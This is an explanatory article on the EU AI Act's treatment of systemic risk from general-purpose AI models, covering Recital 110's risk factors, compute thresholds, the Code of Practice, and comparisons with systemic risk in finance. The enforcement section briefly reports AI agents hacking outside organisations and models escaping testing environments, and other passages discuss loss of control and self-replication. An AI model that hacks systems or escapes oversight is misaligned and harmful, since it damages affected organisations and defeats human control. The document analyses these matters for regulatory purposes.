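# Factors that increase systemic risk from general-purpose AI models: capability, reach, autonomy, tool access and guardrail removal

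## The EU law that lists these factors

General-purpose AI models can do many different tasks, such as writing, translating, programming and analysing images, and companies can build them into many different products. The European Commission, the EU's executive, describes systemic risk as the risk of large-scale harm from the most advanced of these models at a given time, or from other models with an equivalent impact. The term in this sense comes from the EU's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, which entered into force on 1 August 2024. The Act requires companies that develop models with systemic risk to assess and reduce that risk.

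One sentence in the Act's preamble also lists factors that affect the size of the risk. It starts with capability and reach (how widely people use a model), then adds the model's autonomy, its access to tools, the types of input and output it handles, how its developer releases it, how easily someone can remove its safeguards, and several others. The lawmakers gave no evidence for the list in the text itself, so each factor should be treated as a claim that needs testing.

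### Models and systems

A model is the trained program itself, while a system also includes whatever makes the model usable, such as an interface, tools and filters. The definitions are in the European Commission's text of *Article 3*. Under point 63, a general-purpose model is one that displays "significant generality", performs a wide range of distinct tasks competently, and can be built into various downstream systems. The definition applies however the provider puts the model on the market, but it excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before market release.

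ChatGPT is a system built on OpenAI's general-purpose models. If a bank licenses one of those models for its customer-service page, the bank becomes a "downstream provider" under point 68, and the same model is then part of two systems with different tools, filters and users. This makes systemic risk awkward to regulate, because factors such as tool access depend largely on the system, while the duties concerning systemic risk fall on the model's provider.

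All providers of general-purpose models have some basic duties. A law firm's summary, Hogan Lovells' *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models* (2024), includes technical documentation, information for downstream providers, a copyright policy and a summary of the training content. Article 55 adds four duties for the provider of a model "with systemic risk", who must:

- evaluate the model with state-of-the-art protocols and tools, which includes adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave);
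- assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at Union level, "including their sources", whether they stem from developing the model, placing it on the market or using it;
- track, document and report serious incidents;
- maintain an adequate level of cybersecurity.

These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55*. The words "including their sources" in RGPD's copy of *Article 55* give the factors a basis in binding law, because they require a provider to examine what makes a harm more likely as well as the harm itself.

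### Which models carry systemic risk

Article 3(64) defines high-impact capabilities as those at least equal to the capabilities recorded in the most advanced general-purpose AI models. This threshold therefore rises whenever the leading models improve.

Article 3(65) defines systemic risk by three conditions. The risk must be specific to high-impact capabilities. It must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. And it must be able to spread at scale across the value chain, from the model's provider, through the businesses that build on the model, to the people who use their products. Readers of the Act disagree about how strict these conditions are.

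The European Commission's text of *Article 51* gives two ways for a general-purpose AI model to be classified as having systemic risk. The first is to have high-impact capabilities, as shown by technical tools, indicators and benchmarks. The law presumes a model has these capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps). The second is for the Commission to decide, on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel, that the model has equivalent capabilities or an equivalent impact. The Commission's text of *Recital 111* describes training compute as only "one of the relevant approximations for model capabilities" and calls for benchmarks alongside it. It also acknowledges that the full range of a model's capabilities may be easier to understand once the model is on the market and businesses are working with it.

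The European Commission's text of *Article 52* gives a provider two weeks to notify the Commission after its model meets the capability condition, or after it becomes clear that the model will. The provider may argue that the model, exceptionally, presents no systemic risk, but must substantiate this. If the Commission has designated a model by its own decision, the provider can ask for a reassessment after six months at the earliest and must give new reasons. The Commission must ensure that a list of models with systemic risk is public and up to date.

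For a designation, the Commission has to take seven criteria into account. They are in Springlex's copy of *Annex XIII*:

- the number of parameters, the adjustable values that a model learns in training;
- the quality or size of the data set;
- the training compute, or stand-ins for it such as cost, time or energy consumption;
- the types of input and output, for example text, images or biological sequences;
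- results on benchmarks and evaluations, including the model's adaptability to new tasks, its level of autonomy and scalability, and the tools it has access to;
- reach in the EU market, which the law presumes at 10,000 registered business users in the Union;
- the number of registered end users.

The European Commission seems to take the non-compute criteria seriously. In its guidance on AI agents, it wrote that a model's autonomy or tool use "can be decisive" in a designation. It had already said in *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) that some models below the state of the art may pose systemic risks "through reach, scalability, or scaffolding". Scaffolding is the software around a model that lets it plan, call tools and work in steps.

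Recital 111 and Article 51 differ slightly on reach. Under Recital 111, a model should count as presenting systemic risks if it has high-impact capabilities "or significant impact on the internal market due to its reach", but Article 51 contains no separate test of reach. A popular but less capable model is covered only if the Commission designates it, and even then the risk has to fit a definition based on high-impact capabilities.

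The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July 2026. None of its 43 numbered amendments to the Act changes Article 51, Annex XIII, or the definitions in Article 3(63) to (65). Most of the regulation concerns AI systems. For instance, it postpones the rules for high-risk systems and gives the AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees general-purpose models, sole authority over most systems that a provider builds on its own model. The Commission can still revise the compute threshold and the Annex XIII criteria by delegated act, a form of secondary legislation that takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council objects.

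### The sentence in Recital 110

A recital is a numbered paragraph in a law's preamble that gives reasons for the articles that follow. It is not binding by itself, but courts and regulators use it to interpret the articles, according to *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*, an online guide to the amending regulation. A provider therefore cannot infringe Recital 110, but a court deciding what counts as a "source" of systemic risk under Article 55 would probably consult it. Only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively, so the European Commission's guidelines on general-purpose models are not binding, although the Commission will base its enforcement on them, according to its *General FAQ*.

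According to *Recital 110*, in the European Commission's text, systemic risks "should be understood to increase" as models become more capable and reach more people. They can appear at any stage of a model's life, and they "are influenced by" the other listed factors, including autonomy, tool access and guardrail removal.

| Factor in Recital 110 | Stated effect on risk | Matching criterion in Annex XIII |
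|---|---|---|
| Model capabilities | Increase | Benchmarks and evaluations; parameters, data and compute as proxies |
| Model reach | Increase | Business users and end users |
| Conditions of misuse | Influence | None |
| Reliability | Influence | None |
| Fairness | Influence | None |
| Security | Influence | None |
| Level of autonomy | Influence | Within benchmarks and evaluations |
| Access to tools | Influence | Within benchmarks and evaluations |
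| Novel or combined modalities (types of input and output) | Influence | Types of input and output |
| Release and distribution strategies | Influence | None |
| Potential to remove guardrails | Influence | None |
| "Other factors" | Influence | Open-ended |

The lawmakers specify a direction only for capability and reach, saying that risk increases with both. They probably had to use a neutral verb for the other factors because the list mixes different kinds of things. One would expect the potential to remove guardrails to increase risk, and reliability, fairness and security to reduce it, but a release strategy isn't something a model has more or less of. The evidence may show that more autonomy or tool access also increases risk, but the lawmakers did not say so. Even for capability and reach, "should be understood to" is an instruction about how to read the law, not a finding.

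Annex XIII does not expressly let the Commission designate a model on the basis that its guardrails are easy to remove or that anyone can download it, although lawmakers suggested in Recital 111 that thresholds could take account of how a provider will place a model on the market. Factors without their own criterion in the annex matter mainly after a model has been classified as having systemic risk, when its provider has to assess the sources of that risk.

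The rest of Recital 110 lists harms, including major accidents, disruption of critical sectors, damage to public health and to democratic processes, and the spread of illegal, false or discriminatory content. It then adds concerns from international discussions, among them chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, offensive hacking, loss of control, models that copy themselves or train other models, and chain reactions that could affect an entire city. Tool use appears again here, this time as a risk area, with the control of physical systems and interference with critical infrastructure as examples, so the recital does not cleanly separate causes of risk from the risks themselves.

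### Capabilities, propensities and affordances

The Code of Practice of July 2025 is more orderly. Providers can voluntarily sign it and use it to demonstrate compliance with Articles 53 and 55. Adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance, and lawmakers noted in the 2026 amendments that codes of this kind "do not grant a presumption of conformity". Samwald, Bengio and colleagues wrote the part on models with systemic risk, the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models, Safety and Security Chapter*, and cited Recital 110 as part of the legal basis for its commitment on identifying risks.

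Under that commitment, a provider first lists the risks its model could pose, using the types of risk in Appendix 1.1, incident reports and information about similar models. It then analyses each risk's nature using Appendix 1.2 and its sources using Appendix 1.3, and uses this analysis to decide which risks are systemic. Next, it adds the specified risks in Appendix 1.4, which every signatory must cover regardless of the earlier results, and writes scenarios for each risk it has identified.

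Appendix 1.3 expands the sentence from Recital 110 into three lists of sources of systemic risk. The first covers capabilities, the second propensities, and the third affordances and other sources. A capability is what a model can do when someone uses it to best effect. A propensity is what it tends to do, such as deceive, discriminate or make things up. An affordance is what its setting lets it do through its tools, computing power and permissions.

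A lorry driver illustrates the difference between capabilities, propensities and affordances. Being able to take forty tonnes down an icy mountain road is a capability, and a habit of braking late is a propensity. The keys, a full tank and a lorry without a speed limiter are affordances. An employer can reduce the danger on the road to almost nothing by taking away the keys, or increase it by giving a driver who brakes late a bigger lorry, and neither changes the driver's skill or habits.

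The same terms help sort the recital's factors. Reliability and fairness are largely matters of propensity, while tool access is an affordance. Reach, release strategy and conditions of misuse concern the world around the model, so they belong with the other sources. Autonomy is partly a capability and partly an affordance, since a model may be able to work for hours without supervision but lack permission to do so, or vice versa.

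Affordances can change after training, when a provider or customer connects the model to something new. Samwald and colleagues allowed for this by having signatories run lighter evaluations at set trigger points throughout the model's life. A trigger can be a change in user access or affordances, as well as an amount of training compute. Signatories' assessments should also cover the system architecture, the other software around the model, and the computing resources available when it runs, as far as the provider can reasonably foresee them. This partly addresses the problem that the duty falls on the model's provider while the risks depend on the whole system.

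### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission gained the power to enforce Article 55 on 2 August 2026, a year after the article began to apply. It can now evaluate models, restrict access to the market, and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, as Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

On 24 August the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information. Providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about Article 55, according to Mätzler, a lawyer who represents model providers, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, confirmed the first use of the new powers in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*; the questions concerned cybersecurity, safety and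 copyright.

By then, AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic had hacked into outside organisations, including Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. On 11 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier told journalists that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or even recall models "in extreme cases", as quoted in Cornelißen's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026). By 9 October, the Commission had demanded information about the incidents from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026).

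In November the Commission asked further questions, which Uuk (2026) summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. It asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the two companies had changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices in response. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor. In late November it was still gathering information. The newsletter also covers an open letter to EU leaders whose signatories want the Commission to move on to evaluations, market removal and fines where necessary. They object that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves, and want the EU to be able to check claims about compute use and evaluation results.

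It is unclear whether the Act covers these incidents. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the question of whether it applies to models that escape from a testing environment, and *AI must remain under human direction* (Constantin, 2026) reported that lawyers disagree. The definition in Article 3(63) excludes models used only for research and development before release. Recital 97, in the copy on artificialintelligenceact.eu, also exempts a company's purely internal use of its own model if that use is not essential to a product or service for others and does not affect people's rights. But the same recital requires models with systemic risk to meet their obligations at all times, and Article 55 requires providers to assess systemic risks, including those that stem from a model's development.

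## What makes a risk systemic

Economists and bank regulators used the term "systemic risk" long before the AI Act. In finance, it means the risk of failures that spread through a system, or hit most of it at once, because its parts depend on one another or on the same thing. The Act's lawmakers adopted the term but restricted it to risks tied to the capabilities of the most advanced models. The main dispute about their definition is whether that restriction makes sense.

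### Systemic risk in finance

*What Is Systemic Risk* (Kaufman and Scott, 2003) defines systemic risk as the risk of "breakdowns in an entire system", as distinct from breakdowns in single parts. Its sign is correlation among the parts, with most or all of them doing badly together. For example, a cluster of bank failures across a country could be systemic, but one failed bank isn't enough.

The term "systemic risk" is used for three different ideas. A macroshock is a disruption big enough to hit most of the economy at nearly the same time. In a chain reaction, Bank A defaults on what it owes Bank B. If B loses more than its capital (the owners' money that absorbs losses), B defaults on Bank C, and so on. In a common shock, one bank's losses make depositors and lenders suspicious of every bank with similar investments, even banks it owes nothing, and they pull their money out before anyone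 has worked out which banks are in trouble.

Kaufman and Scott found little evidence in the United States of a chain reaction in which one bank's failure causes others to fail. When Continental Illinois, then the country's seventh-largest bank, failed in 1984, nearly 2,300 other banks had deposits with it or had lent it money. The federal deposit insurer protected all of them. Congressional staff calculated that without that protection, only 27 banks would have become insolvent even if creditors had lost 60 cents on the dollar, more than ten times the actual loss. When trouble did spread between US banks, it was almost exclusively to those with similar exposures to the same shock.

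Studies disagree about how much contagion contributed to bank failures in the Depression. Schwarcz (2008), in *Systemic Risk*, cites one that attributes a third to a half of the failures to contagion and chains of illiquidity, and another that attributes most of them to the banks' own weaknesses.

Schwarcz also compared existing definitions and found that they disagreed about what triggers a systemic event, what its consequences are, and whose losses count. They shared only a trigger that causes a chain of bad economic consequences. In his own working definition, an economic shock sets off a chain of failures among markets or institutions, or a chain of significant losses to financial institutions, and capital then becomes more expensive or harder to get. The definition requires both a way for the damage to spread and a specific harm to the wider economy.

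One of Schwarcz's examples is Long-Term Capital Management, an investment fund that nearly defaulted in 1998. The US Federal Reserve brokered a settlement of its debts because it feared that a default would make other firms rush to sell and cause some markets to stop working. Schwarcz argued that the fund was dangerous because of the size of its exposure to other institutions, and that its legal type had little to do with it.

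The European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 1092/2010* (2010) set up the European Systemic Risk Board to monitor the stability of the EU's financial system. Since a 2019 amendment, the regulation has defined systemic risk as a risk of disruption in the financial system that could seriously harm the real economy, in the Union or in one or more member states, and the functioning of the internal market. It adds that all types of financial intermediaries, markets and infrastructure may be systemically important "to some degree", so an institution doesn't have to be large or sophisticated to qualify.

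### Large, widespread and catastrophic risks

A loose definition of systemic risk covers almost any big misfortune. The Atlanta Fed's *What Is Systemic Risk Anyway* (2009) raises this objection to a definition that would also include an earthquake, a large rise in the oil price or a coup, although it leaves open whether such events should count. Schwarcz warned against using the term after the fact as a political label for any large financial failure.

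A risk can also be widespread without being systemic. Road accidents kill many people every year, but one crash rarely causes another in the next town, and hospitals can plan for a fairly steady number. Schwarcz draws a related distinction in finance between systemic and "systematic" risk. Systematic risk is the risk of ordinary market downturns, which affect nearly every investor and nobody can avoid by diversifying. He didn't want regulators to suppress it, because such downturns help markets correct themselves.

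Catastrophic risk is about how bad the outcome is. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* uses the term for AI risks with potentially "widespread, severe and difficult-to-reverse consequences". A dam burst that drowns a valley is a catastrophe but not necessarily a systemic failure, since other dams may be safe. If card payments failed across a country for an afternoon, the failure would be systemic, but most people would recover by the evening.

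### The Act's definition and the Code's characteristics

The financial definitions identify a system that might break down, which for a central bank is payments and credit. The three conditions in Article 3(65) of the AI Act (advanced capabilities, market impact and spread across the value chain) don't identify such a system. The Act refers instead to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and "society as a whole".

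The condition about spreading comes closest to the financial idea, but the direction is different. Under the Act, harm spreads from a single model down the value chain, whereas in a chain reaction among banks, each bank that is harmed damages the next. The financial definitions have no equivalent to the condition about capabilities. The collapse of even an old-fashioned, badly run bank can be systemic if enough other institutions depend on it.

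The Code of Practice adds detail. Its Appendix 1.2, in the copy on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, repeats the Act's three conditions as "essential characteristics" and adds six "contributing characteristics". Two of the six come from Recital 110: the risk increases with a model's capabilities, or with its reach. The other four concern how the harm unfolds:

- High velocity means that the harm can arrive faster than anyone can put countermeasures in place.
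- A compounding or cascading risk can trigger other systemic risks or chain reactions.
- A risk is difficult or impossible to reverse if its effects are permanent or would take extraordinary effort, money or time to repair.
- Asymmetric impact means that a few actors or events can cause damage out of all proportion to their number.

The appendix doesn't say how many of these characteristics a risk must have. Cascades are central to much of the financial literature, but here they are only one contributing characteristic. Another is asymmetric impact, where a single person or small group can do enormous damage. A bank regulator would probably treat such an actor as a trigger for systemic risk.

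The four "specified systemic risks" in Appendix 1.4 are:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents, for instance because a model makes such weapons much easier to develop;
- loss of control, where people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model;
- cyber offence, meaning large-scale, sophisticated attacks, including attacks on critical infrastructure;
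- harmful manipulation, meaning the strategic distortion of what large populations or important decision-makers believe or do.

Other risks can also count as systemic. The Code's examples include risks to non-discrimination, privacy, the environment, non-human welfare and democratic processes, as well as risks from concentration of power. Under the Code, the provider decides which of these are systemic. It must therefore always assess the risk from biological weapons, but it assesses discrimination as a systemic risk only if its own analysis identifies it as one.

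### Four criteria and four levels

Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh, in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2026), think the Act's definition is too narrow. They drew four criteria from definitions used in finance, nuclear safety, climate research and the study of complex systems. The first is the scale and scope of the harm. The second is collective harm, which is more than the sum of the harms to individuals, as when people stop trusting courts or news altogether. The third is irreversibility. The fourth is complexity, meaning that the parts interact so closely that a small failure can spread in ways nobody fully predicted.

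They set no numerical thresholds, so applying the criteria still takes a lot of judgement. They are more concrete about where systemic failures can arise, and distinguish four levels:

- A single model can cause a systemic failure if many services depend on it. A bias in one leading language model could affect hiring, lending and content moderation together.
- Several models can fail together because they have similar training data or designs. In a financial market, such models might all react to bad news in the same way and make prices swing further.
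- A model can become part of a large platform. If a search engine shows AI-written answers, for example, a model's mistake can reach millions of people who never chose to use a chatbot.
- A model can become part of an institution, such as a police force that uses past records to decide where to send patrols. If the records are biased, the patrols produce more biased records.

Only the first level concerns a single model, and even there the danger comes from how many services rely on it. None of the four levels requires an advanced model. Their main objection to the AI Act is that it starts from the properties of a single component, while decades of research on systemic risk have focused on how components interact. Their concept also extends well beyond the Act's rules on general-purpose models, since it includes the police example, and predictive policing software is usually built for one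 purpose.

### What "specific to high-impact capabilities" means

Much depends on the word "specific" in Article 3(65). Hacker and colleagues discuss three ways to read it.

On the category reading, an entire type of risk, such as cyberattacks or disinformation, would be systemic only if it were specific to the most advanced models. Few types would qualify, because older models can also help with both.

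On the level reading, the size of the risk has to be specific to the most advanced models. Article 3(2) of the Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity, so a risk qualifies if that combination is significantly higher for the most advanced models than for others. For example, older models may give some help to a person who wants to build a biological weapon, but the risk is still systemic if the newest models help much more. A risk that is roughly the same for old and new models doesn't qualify, however high it is.

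On the capability reading, a risk would count as systemic if it came from something the most advanced models can do, such as writing text or generating images, even if other models can do it too. This reading would include large-scale discrimination and hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact).

Hacker and colleagues would prefer an open formulation like this, but they conclude that the level reading prevails. The level reading fits Article 3(2) and the statement in Recital 110 that systemic risks increase with capabilities. The capability reading fits badly with the rest of the law. Article 51 ties high-impact capabilities to benchmarks and training compute, which would make little sense if ordinary text generation counted as one. The Commission's guidelines also treat these capabilities as specific to the most advanced models. The Code gives the level reading some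 further support, because signatories should interpret Appendix 1, where it is in doubt, in light of the probability and severity of harm.

They regret this result for three reasons. Less advanced models have already caused serious harm, for instance by producing sexual images of real people without their consent. A model can stop counting as a source of systemic risk just because a competitor releases a better one, even though the same people still use it for the same things. (The fixed compute threshold reduces this problem in practice, because an old model trained with more than 10^25 operations should keep its legal presumption until its provider successfully contests it.) And if progress stalled, it would be unclear which models were the "most advanced".

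Hallucinations are hard to call specific to the best models, because studies suggest that they become less frequent as models improve. The Code still lists them among the possible sources of systemic risk, but Hacker and colleagues see only a "narrow road" to including them. A better model's false statements may be more convincing, so people may be more likely to act on them.

They also see a problem with the reference to the "Union market". If it meant only economic effects, damage to democratic debate might not count as systemic. They argue for interpreting it more broadly, so that fundamental rights are part of the legal order that makes up the market, and would eventually delete the condition. The EU's Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms, has the same legal basis and doesn't limit systemic risk to market effects or to the most advanced services.

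### The case for covering only a few providers

By contrast, the chairs and vice-chairs who drafted the Code's safety chapter assumed that "only about 5-15 providers" would have to meet the systemic-risk obligations. In a statement on the Future of Life Institute page, they explained that they assumed this because they saw the link to the most advanced capabilities as the core of the Act's definition. They warned that hundreds of models might pass the compute threshold within a few years and asked the Commission to act, for example by updating the threshold or making it easier for providers to contest the presumption.

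A strong practical argument also supports this. The Code's heavy duties include independent external evaluations in most cases, and evaluation teams should usually have at least 20 working days for each risk. The AI Office also has limited staff; the chairs wanted its safety unit to grow to 100 people. If it had to supervise hundreds of models, it would have less time for the few that might escape human control or help someone build a weapon. Waiting for evidence of those dangers could do the most harm, because the first serious incident might be irreversible. Harms from older models are easier to observe, and other laws already address some of them. The AI Act itself treats recruitment as a high-risk use and regulates the AI systems employers use for it, although lawmakers have postponed those rules until December 2027.

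Industry also wants a higher threshold. When the Commission proposed amending the Act in November 2025, the technology lobby group CCIA complained that the amendments left an "outdated" compute threshold in place (Euronews, 2025). CCIA's members include Amazon, Apple and Google, so it has an obvious interest in lighter rules, but on this point it agreed with the safety chapter's drafters.

The Commission's position seems less strict than the chairs'. According to SCL's summary for technology lawyers, *European Commission issues guidance for general-purpose AI models under the AI Act*, the obligations apply to the "most advanced or impactful" models, and the risks include those to fundamental rights as well as loss of control.

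The two sides disagree less than it first appears, since Hacker and colleagues accept that lawmakers may limit the duties to a few providers, whether to spare small companies, to have a clear rule or to concentrate enforcement on the most likely sources of risk. They want the law to present this as a policy choice, separate from the question of which models can cause systemic harm. That seems right, because a shortage of inspectors can justify inspecting only some models but has no bearing on whether the others are safe. The current wording also creates a practical problem, since no model provider has a duty to look for a systemic harm that comes from an older, widely used model unless that model is classified for some other reason.

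### A different meaning in the International AI Safety Report

Yoshua Bengio, who chaired one of the Code's working groups, also chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, a review of the scientific evidence by more than 100 experts. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses the same term for almost the opposite set of risks. It defines systemic risks as those that result from "widespread deployment" of highly capable general-purpose AI across society and the economy, and notes in a footnote that the EU uses the term differently (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026).

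The International AI Safety Report 2026 sorts risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. It places the four systemic risks specified in the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice in the first two categories. Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and manipulation count as malicious use, and loss of control counts as a malfunction. The report's systemic category covers effects on the labour market and on human autonomy, such as the loss of critical thinking skills when people rely on AI. These effects build up through millions of ordinary uses, without an attacker or a faulty model. The evidence for them was still mixed when the report came out in February 2026. The report found no effect on overall employment, but some signs of falling demand for early-career workers in occupations exposed to AI, such as writing.

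In a separate chapter on institutional challenges, Bengio and colleagues describe the risk that most resembles a banking crisis. They warn that a few models underpin applications in healthcare, finance and education, so one fault can spread to all of them. Models from different developers may also share weaknesses because they seem to process information in similar ways.

### Three test cases

The definitions give different answers in three hypothetical cases.

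| Definition | A frontier model helps one attacker | An old model discriminates in thousands of hiring decisions | A model fails in every hospital at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaufman and Scott | Only if the attack breaks a whole system | Probably not | Yes |
| AI Act, level reading | Yes, if the model adds enough to the danger | No | Only if advanced capabilities raise the risk |
| Hacker and colleagues | Depends on the damage | Yes, if it affects much of a protected group | Yes |
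| Bengio and colleagues | No, this is malicious use | Bias is outside the 2026 report's scope | Yes by definition, but covered in another chapter |

The attacker is the easiest case under the Code, which lists biological weapons and cyber offence as specified risks. The case fits the Act's own wording less well, because one person at the end of the value chain doesn't obviously "propagate" anything across it. The best answer is probably that the same help would be available through every product built on the model. The case also fits poorly into Hacker and colleagues' four levels. Their single-model level covers failures of a widely adopted model, but here the model may have worked exactly as the attacker wished, and nobody else has to have used it. In financial terms, the attack would be the shock, and it would be more likely to bring down a system if it hit a payment network than if it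 hit one company.

The Act's definition excludes the risk in the hiring case because an older model poses it. Hacker and colleagues argue that large-scale discrimination can count under the Act when the most advanced models cause it. They cite research in which implicit bias increased with model size in two model families, but they acknowledge that the overall evidence is mixed. They therefore also point out that companies use advanced models more widely and people trust them more. This second argument is about reach, and it doesn't apply to an old model that thousands of employers still use.

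Whether decisions are correlated also matters more than how many there are. An applicant rejected by mistake can try elsewhere if employers' mistakes are unrelated, but if thousands of employers use the same model, it may reject the same person every time, which can shut them out of an entire occupation. Even so, a few thousand decisions are a small part of Europe's labour market, so this harm would be better described as serious and widespread than as systemic in the financial sense.

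The hospital case is the closest to a financial crisis. Suppose that most hospitals use one model to summarise patient records, and an update makes it leave out allergies. They would all make the same kind of mistake at the same time, and none could rely on a neighbouring hospital to take its patients. Something like a bank run could also happen. Once one hospital reported the fault, others might switch off every product that used the model before checking whether theirs was affected, and staff would have to go back to paper.

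Under the level reading of the Act, though, the answer depends on why the hospitals chose that model. If only a frontier model could do the work, its capabilities helped create the dependence, and the risk might count as specific to those capabilities. If a much older model could have done it just as well, the patients would be in the same danger, but the risk would fall outside the definition. Nearly all of the danger in the hospitals comes from reach, whereas the lone attacker is dangerous because of the model's capability.

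## Why more capable models are said to carry more risk

A lone attacker gains from a frontier model only if it can do something that he can't. The statement in Recital 110 that systemic risk increases with capabilities depends on the same idea. The lawmakers didn't spell out an argument for it, but the usual one has four premises:

1. Some of the worst harms, such as an attack with a biological weapon, take skills that few people have.
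2. General-purpose models gain those skills as their general ability grows.
3. Someone will use the skills to do harm, or a model will do so by itself.
4. Defences don't improve fast enough to make up for this.

Some invented figures illustrate why the spread of a skill could matter. Suppose one person in a million wants to cause mass death, one in ten thousand has the skill to do it with a pathogen, and the two are unrelated. Among eight billion people, 8,000 would have the wish, but on average fewer than one of them would also have the skill. If a model gave the skill to one person in a hundred, about 80 people would have both.

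### Objections to the premises

The argument that more capable models carry more risk applies mainly to harms where expertise is what attackers lack. Someone who wants to grow a virus also needs equipment, materials, money and a lot of hands-on practice, and better instructions don't supply any of these. Other harms take almost no skill. Older models were already good enough to produce sexual images of real people without their consent, as Hacker and colleagues pointed out.

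In *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks*, Vanschoren (2025) warned that a model with mediocre general scores might still help with a nuclear or cyber attack, and that high capability doesn't necessarily mean high risk. However, many dangerous tasks consist largely of ordinary ones. Looking for a security hole in order to fix it is much the same work as looking for one in order to break in, so it would be hard to train a model that is excellent at the first and useless at the second.

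The premise about use combines the claim that people will misuse models with the claim that models will cause harm by themselves. It is fairly safe to assume that some people will misuse a widely available model, because only a few users need to have bad intentions and get past the guardrails. The claim about models is more contested, because a model would need the propensity to cause harm as well as the capability, and it could become more skilled without becoming more inclined to misbehave.

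Defenders can use the same models as attackers. For example, a company can use one to find and fix holes in its own software before anyone else finds them. A skill that is dangerous when it first appears may also become less so as people adapt to it. But how long this takes depends on the field. A software company can send out a patch within days, while a new vaccine usually takes much longer.

### Training compute as a stand-in for capability

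Regulators can't test a model before it exists, and a finished model has too many possible uses to test each one. Training compute can substitute for testing because the developer knows it in advance. Heim (2024) argued in *(Training) Compute Thresholds* that it is the most suitable metric for identifying models that deserve closer scrutiny. He then worked with Erben, Negele and Sevilla on a study of the EU threshold for the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service.

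Supporters of compute thresholds give several practical reasons for using them. Developers have to plan large training runs, so they can estimate beforehand how much compute a run will use. Outsiders can check that estimate against the hardware without seeing the model's design. Compute is also expensive, so a threshold mostly affects companies that can afford to comply.

Language models learn by predicting the next token (a word or part of a word), and they make smaller errors when developers train them with more compute. Erben and colleagues show this trend in data on 231 language models. Compute is less closely tied to useful skills. It helps predict a model's average performance over many tasks, but it is unreliable for any single task. This makes it less useful to a regulator worried about one dangerous skill than to one who wants to know which models are strongest overall.

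For most language models, a simple rule gives a good estimate:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The 6 is the approximate number of operations the computer does per parameter for each token. Making a prediction takes about two, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more.

For a model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, multiplying the two numbers and then multiplying by six gives 3.6 × 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP). That is more than three times the Act's threshold of 10^25. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released in 2024, is close to this example. The same calculation gives 3.8 × 10^25 for it, and a more detailed one gives 4.06 × 10^25.

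A second way to estimate compute is to multiply the number of chips by their peak speed, the length of the training run and the share of peak speed they actually reach, usually between 20% and 60%. Meta used 16,384 chips, each capable of about 10^15 operations per second. At 40% of peak speed, they would need about 67 days to perform 3.8 × 10^25 operations, which is consistent with the two to four months that training runs of this size usually last.

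The rule counts only the parameters that a model uses for each token. Models known as mixtures of experts use only a small share of their parameters at a time. If the model in the example used 40 billion of its 400 billion parameters for each token, training it would take 3.6 × 10^24 operations, well under the threshold.

### Why compute has become a weaker guide

Developers keep finding ways to get more ability out of the same amount of training, such as using better data. Erben and colleagues cite a small model with 1.3 billion parameters whose score on a set of school maths problems rose from 45% to 68% after further training on high-quality synthetic data (data written by other models). This took only about 2% as much compute as the original training. Small models still seem to reason less flexibly across subjects, so size probably still matters.

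The law is harder to apply to distillation, in which a smaller model learns from the outputs of a larger one and so gets some of the benefit of the larger model's compute. It's unclear whether that compute should count towards the smaller model's total. Erben and colleagues would exclude the compute used to generate synthetic data that other developers could reuse, because it's hard to trace and doesn't directly change the model's parameters. They acknowledge that this is hard to reconcile with Recital 111, which lists synthetic data generation among the methods that improve a model's capabilities before release.

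A model can also perform better by using more compute after training, when it is answering a user. Reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o1, work through a problem in many intermediate steps before they answer. This makes the system more capable, but the extra compute isn't counted in the model's training compute.

Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, treat fine-tuning (further training of an existing model), distillation, expanding an existing model into a larger one, and using extra computing when a model runs as possible loopholes. The European Commission has partly addressed fine-tuning by other companies. Under its guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model normally becomes a provider itself only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. Most fine-tuning uses far less. Erben and colleagues estimate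 that one important stage of Llama 3.1 405B's fine-tuning took about 1% as much compute as the main training run.

Compute still matters. The techniques that use less compute still seem to depend on a large initial training run, and so far companies have mostly used their efficiency gains to build larger models instead of spending less. But the threshold is a better guide to who can afford to build a frontier model than to how capable a particular model is.

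### How many models are over the threshold

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI development, has identified 33 publicly known models that probably took at least 10^25 operations to train. Another 22 probably fall below that threshold but may have reached it. The list ends in mid-2025, so the true number must be considerably higher by now. In April 2026, Bertuzzi reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models were expected to pass the threshold in the following months.

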